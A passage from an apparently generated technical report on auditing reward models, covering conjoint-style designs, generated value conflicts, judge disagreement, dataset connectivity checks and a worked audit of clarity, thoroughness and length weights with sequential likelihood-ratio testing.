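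*Conjoint Internal Validity Under Alternative Profile Presentations* (Green, Helsen and Shandler, 1988) compared weights estimated from profiles with independent attributes and from more realistic profiles with correlated ones. Weights from profiles that did not match the new choices in this respect predicted those choices as well as weights from profiles that did. However, the models in the study were given a list of the relevant attributes, whereas a reward model has to extract them from text. For an audit, it seems safest to estimate the weights on options with independent attributes, then use realistic options to measure how often errors in the weights change the outcome.

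### Generated conflicts between values

Hotel attributes are easy to vary, but values such as fairness and loyalty have no natural units, so researchers have language models write situations in which two values support different actions. ConflictScope does this for pairs of values drawn from a list. Liu and colleagues used it to measure the side effects of training on one value at a time. Their 66 values gave 2,145 pairs. They removed pairs with very similar descriptions, which left 2,029, and generated 20 scenarios for each. Only 11,188 of the roughly 40,600 scenarios passed the quality checks, an average of five or six per pair. The full set is large enough to study broad patterns, but five or six scenarios are far too few to estimate the trade-off between two particular values.

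*Probing the Structure and Dynamics of LLM Value Expression through Value Conflicts* (2026) takes its conflicts from Schwartz's psychological theory of basic values, which arranges ten values in a circle with opposed motives on opposite sides. The paper uses 12 opposed pairs, such as power against concern for everyone's welfare. Choosing pairs this way makes real conflicts more likely, but it covers fewer of the trade-offs that arise when people use a chatbot.

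The largest such test covers the written specifications that companies use to guide their models. Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025), in *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, began with 3,307 values that Anthropic's Claude had expressed in real conversations and sampled 150,000 random pairs. For each pair, a language model wrote a request that set the two values against each other, plus two versions in which the user leaned towards one side. In one request, a user asks for a paragraph promising the board, without caveats, that moving to cloud computing will halve IT costs. Removing failed attempts left more than 410,000 requests, from which the researchers kept a varied subset of 300,000.

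Twelve models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI answered the requests. For each request, Claude 4 Opus wrote a scale from 0 (strongly opposes a value) to 6 (strongly favours it), and the researchers used the scale to score every answer. They calculated the standard deviation of the 12 scores for each of the two values and used the larger one to measure disagreement. At least two models differed meaningfully on over 220,000 requests, and the models diverged strongly on more than 70,000.

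Strong disagreement among models was often a sign of problems in the specification. On requests where the five OpenAI models gave similar answers, all five violated OpenAI's published specification 0.7% of the time. On requests where they disagreed most, all five violated it 9.7% of the time. Some of these requests exposed contradictions in the specification, such as a rule to assume good intentions that conflicted with a safety rule.

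The design needs no human labels and finds conflicts that a developer might not think of. But models can also disagree when several answers are acceptable, and the measure would miss a bad trade-off that all the models make. Zhang and colleagues also note that both the values and most of the scoring came from Claude. Each request also fixes how much is at stake. To find an exchange rate, researchers would have to vary the stakes within a scenario, for instance by making the promised saving 5%, 20% or 50%, and see when the model changes its answer.

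### When judges disagree

Judges differ even when they have a written specification to apply. In the same study, three language models judged whether answers complied with OpenAI's specification, and any two agreed only about 70% of the time. Human judges who compare conflicting options often have no such document, so they may reasonably apply different exchange rates between attributes.

Averaging judges' choices can conceal disagreement about a trade-off. Suppose half the judges give clarity a weight of 0.25 and thoroughness 0.75, and the other half reverse those weights. One answer is three units clearer and the other is three units more thorough. The first group picks the thorough answer 82% of the time and the second group 18%, so the thorough answer wins half the comparisons overall, as it would if every judge were indifferent.

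Asking the same people to judge some pairs twice distinguishes the two cases. In this example, a judge would repeat their choice about 70% of the time, but an indifferent judge only 50% of the time. With 50 repeated pairs, a developer would detect the difference about four times in five. The repeats have to be far enough apart that judges don't remember their first choice.

The average effect of an attribute on the chance of being chosen, the usual measure in randomised surveys, also hides disagreement. *Do job seekers value procedure in AI hiring only for error correction?* (2026) notes that this average mixes the direction of people's preferences with their strength, so its sign can differ from the majority's preference. If extra length makes 60% of judges 5 percentage points more likely to choose an answer and makes the other 40% of judges 20 points less likely to choose it, the average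 effect is −5 points, even though most judges prefer longer answers.

When two groups have different exchange rates, more data cannot produce a single rate that is correct for both. In the example, a reward model with equal weights would match the average of the two groups but be wrong for each. The audit should report the difference between the groups so that the developer can choose a rate openly or let users choose their own.

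### Checking coverage before training

A developer can look for missing conflicts before anyone labels a comparison. Pukdee and colleagues, who found that learning depends on score gaps and the connections between options, define a measure of connectivity. For each pair of candidate scoring rules, they average the squared difference between the score gaps the two rules predict on the training comparisons, then divide it by how much the rules differ on the test answers. Connectivity is the lowest of these ratios. A low value means that some pair of rules looks nearly the same in training but very different in the test.

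For a weighted sum, this reduces to a calculation on the covariances of the attributes. With clarity and thoroughness correlated at 0.9 in training, and the measure scaled so that a matched test gives 1, connectivity is 0.1 for an uncorrelated test and about 0.05 for a test with a correlation of −0.9. The paper also proves a lower limit on test accuracy:

accuracy ≥ share of test pairs with a true gap of at least k − C / (k² × connectivity),

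where k can be any positive number and C shrinks as the training set grows. Cutting connectivity to a tenth makes the last term ten times as large. More data can compensate for this, but nothing compensates for true gaps that are mostly tiny.

Pukdee and colleagues calculated both factors for four public datasets. They trained a simple reward model on 10,000 comparisons from each dataset and tested the four models on UltraFeedback answers, using labels from a stronger reward model.

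| Training data | Average learned score gap | Connectivity to the test (× 10⁻⁴) | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 10.8 | 3.3 | 74.0% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 10.5 | 0.9 | 74.8% |
| SHP | 8.8 | 15.1 | 78.4% |
| UltraFeedback | 11.3 | 9.0 | 82.2% |

The two safety datasets have the lowest connectivity and the lowest accuracy, as the theory predicts. But four datasets are weak evidence, and PKU-SafeRLHF was slightly more accurate than HH-RLHF despite having about a quarter of its connectivity. In simulations, low connectivity reliably predicted poor accuracy, but high connectivity did not guarantee good accuracy.

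The check requires only computing time, and the pair of rules with the lowest ratio helps identify which comparisons to collect next. But the check depends on the test answers. If clarity and thoroughness are as strongly correlated in those answers as in training, the measure will look good no matter how poorly the data determine the exchange rate.

### Attributes nobody listed

Except for the connectivity check, these designs start from a list of attributes or values, and the most damaging attribute may be missing from it. UNMASK searches for such attributes. A language model reads unlabelled training examples and proposes surface patterns, each written as a line of code that returns true or false for any text. UNMASK keeps the patterns that predict the labels in one part of the data and again in another. It then has a language model edit each pattern out of some examples without changing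 the correct label, and checks whether the trained model's prediction shifts.

On MNLI, the search produced ten patterns, including several forms of word overlap and the use of negative words. The editing test confirmed that BERT relied on nine of them and RoBERTa on six. One pattern was very strongly associated with a label, but neither model relied on it. Correlation in the data therefore helped to find candidate patterns but did not reliably show what each model had learned.

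Ravuru and Srivastava also ran the search, without the editing test, on RewardBench 2, a collection of comparisons for testing reward models. Length, markdown headers and list items predicted the labels in some categories. In the safety category, apologetic refusals always had the same label. But refusing may have been the right answer to those requests, so someone still has to decide whether each pattern is a shortcut or a sign of something people value.

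The method requires no human labelling, but it can find only patterns that fit in a line of code. It would miss a reward model's bias towards a confident tone or a particular political outlook. In one category of RewardBench 2, it tested 95 patterns and kept none, which could mean that there were no shortcuts or that the search could not express them.

### An audit of clarity, thoroughness and length

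Suppose a developer wants a reward model to weight clarity at 0.25, thoroughness at 0.75 and length at zero. In the training data, the clearer answer is usually also more thorough and longer. The developer suspects that the model has swapped the weights for clarity and thoroughness, as in the rival model from the start of this report, or has learned to reward length.

If every pair differs by one unit on each attribute, there are four kinds of pair, or cells. The table shows how often the clearer answer should win under the intended weights and under each fault. In the last column, the model adds 0.5 for each unit of length.

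| The clearer answer is also | Intended weights | Swapped weights | Length bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| more thorough and longer | 73% | 73% | 82% |
| more thorough and shorter | 73% | 73% | 62% |
| less thorough and longer | 38% | 62% | 50% |
| less thorough and shorter | 38% | 62% | 27% |

Most of the training data falls in the first cell, where swapped weights have no effect and a length bias looks like greater confidence, so the audit should fill all four cells equally. A language model can produce the pairs by rewriting answers to real requests, as long as every version goes through the same number of rewrites. People other than the judges should rate each answer's clarity and thoroughness separately to confirm that it belongs in its cell. The audit also needs pairs with larger conflicts, such as three units against one, because one-unit differences cannot reveal a curved effect or a minimum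 standard.

Next, the developer has the reward model score every pair and regresses its score gaps on the three attribute differences. This gives the model's weights without human labels. The developer uses the labels to check whether people's choices fit the intended weights or the model's.

The number of labels needed depends on how correlated the attributes are in the test and on how the developer uses the labels. Counting how often each set of weights predicts the winner is inefficient because it ignores the strength of the predictions. If one answer is one unit clearer and two units more thorough, the intended weights give it an 85% chance of winning and the swapped weights give it 78%. Both predict the same winner, so accuracy on this pair can't distinguish them, but either result is slightly more likely under one set of weights than the other.

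A likelihood ratio uses this information. It starts at 1, and after each label the developer multiplies it by

P(recorded choice under the intended weights) / P(recorded choice under the model's weights).

Molitor, Gosciak and Lindon (2026), in *Anytime-Valid Inference in Conjoint Experiments*, explain why a developer can check such a ratio after every label. If people's choices follow the model's weights, the chance that the ratio ever reaches 20 is at most 1 in 20. If their choices follow the alternative instead, the chance that it ever falls to 1/20 is also at most 1 in 20. Ordinary significance tests lose their guarantee when researchers check repeatedly and stop when the result suits them.

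For the swapped weights and normally distributed differences, the requirements are roughly as follows.

| Correlation in the test | Labels needed to separate accuracies by two standard errors | Average labels needed to reach a ratio of 20 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 11,000 | 600 |
| 0 | 320 | 60 |
| −0.9 | 100 | 30 |

The two columns apply different standards of evidence, which explains part of the gap. Under the two-standard-error rule, the likelihood method would need about 1,500 labels at a correlation of 0.9, still far fewer than 11,000. The likelihood method's figures also assume that labels are independent and that judges are as consistent as the Bradley-Terry formula implies with these weights. If all the judges' weights were half as large, reaching a ratio of 20 would take nearly twice as many labels, and the 1-in-20 limit would no longer be exact. For surveys without a complete model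 of how people choose, Molitor and colleagues provide approximate versions that also allow for several answers from one person. In the settings they studied, stopping early often reduced the average sample size by more than a quarter.

It is much easier to tell two very different weightings apart than to measure an exchange rate or show that length does not matter. If length has no effect on people's choices, about 1,000 labels (250 in each cell) would give an 80% chance of ruling out a five-point effect. The same labels would be enough to estimate the exchange rate, meaning how many units of clarity make up for one of thoroughness, to within a factor of about 1.7. For a true rate of 3, the interval would run from roughly 1.7 to 5.2. Collecting the labels would take 83 hours at five minutes each.

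Careless judges would weaken these estimates. *What Catches the Eye?* (2026), a study of infographics, recommends excluding people who, when one option is better in every respect, choose it less than 80% of the time. That limit would be too strict for the pairs in this audit. Even judges with exactly the intended weights would choose an answer that leads by one unit on both clarity and thoroughness only 73% of the time. They would choose it 95% of the time if it led by three units on both, so check questions should use gaps of that size.

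The developer should set the conditions for release before collecting any labels. For this audit, reasonable grounds for holding the model back would be:

1. The model's exchange rate between clarity and thoroughness lies outside the 95% interval for people's rate. A model with swapped weights has a rate of one-third and would fail clearly.
2. The data do not rule out a gap of five points between the model and people in how much an extra unit of length raises an answer's chance of winning, after rescaling the model's scores to fit the judges' choices.
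3. The interval for people's exchange rate extends beyond a factor of two in either direction, so that a badly wrong model could pass the first test.
4. Repeated judgements show that people hold clearly different exchange rates, and the developer has not decided which to follow.

The factor of two and the five points are matters of judgement, and a medical chatbot might need stricter limits. But an inconclusive result should always delay release, because otherwise a developer could pass the audit by collecting too few labels. If people turn out to value length, the target for its weight becomes the rate at which they trade it against other attributes, instead of zero.

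If a reward model passes, developers should repeat the audit after preference optimisation, using answers from the trained chatbot. Optimisation can push attributes far beyond the range in which the weights were checked, as happened with the robot arms.
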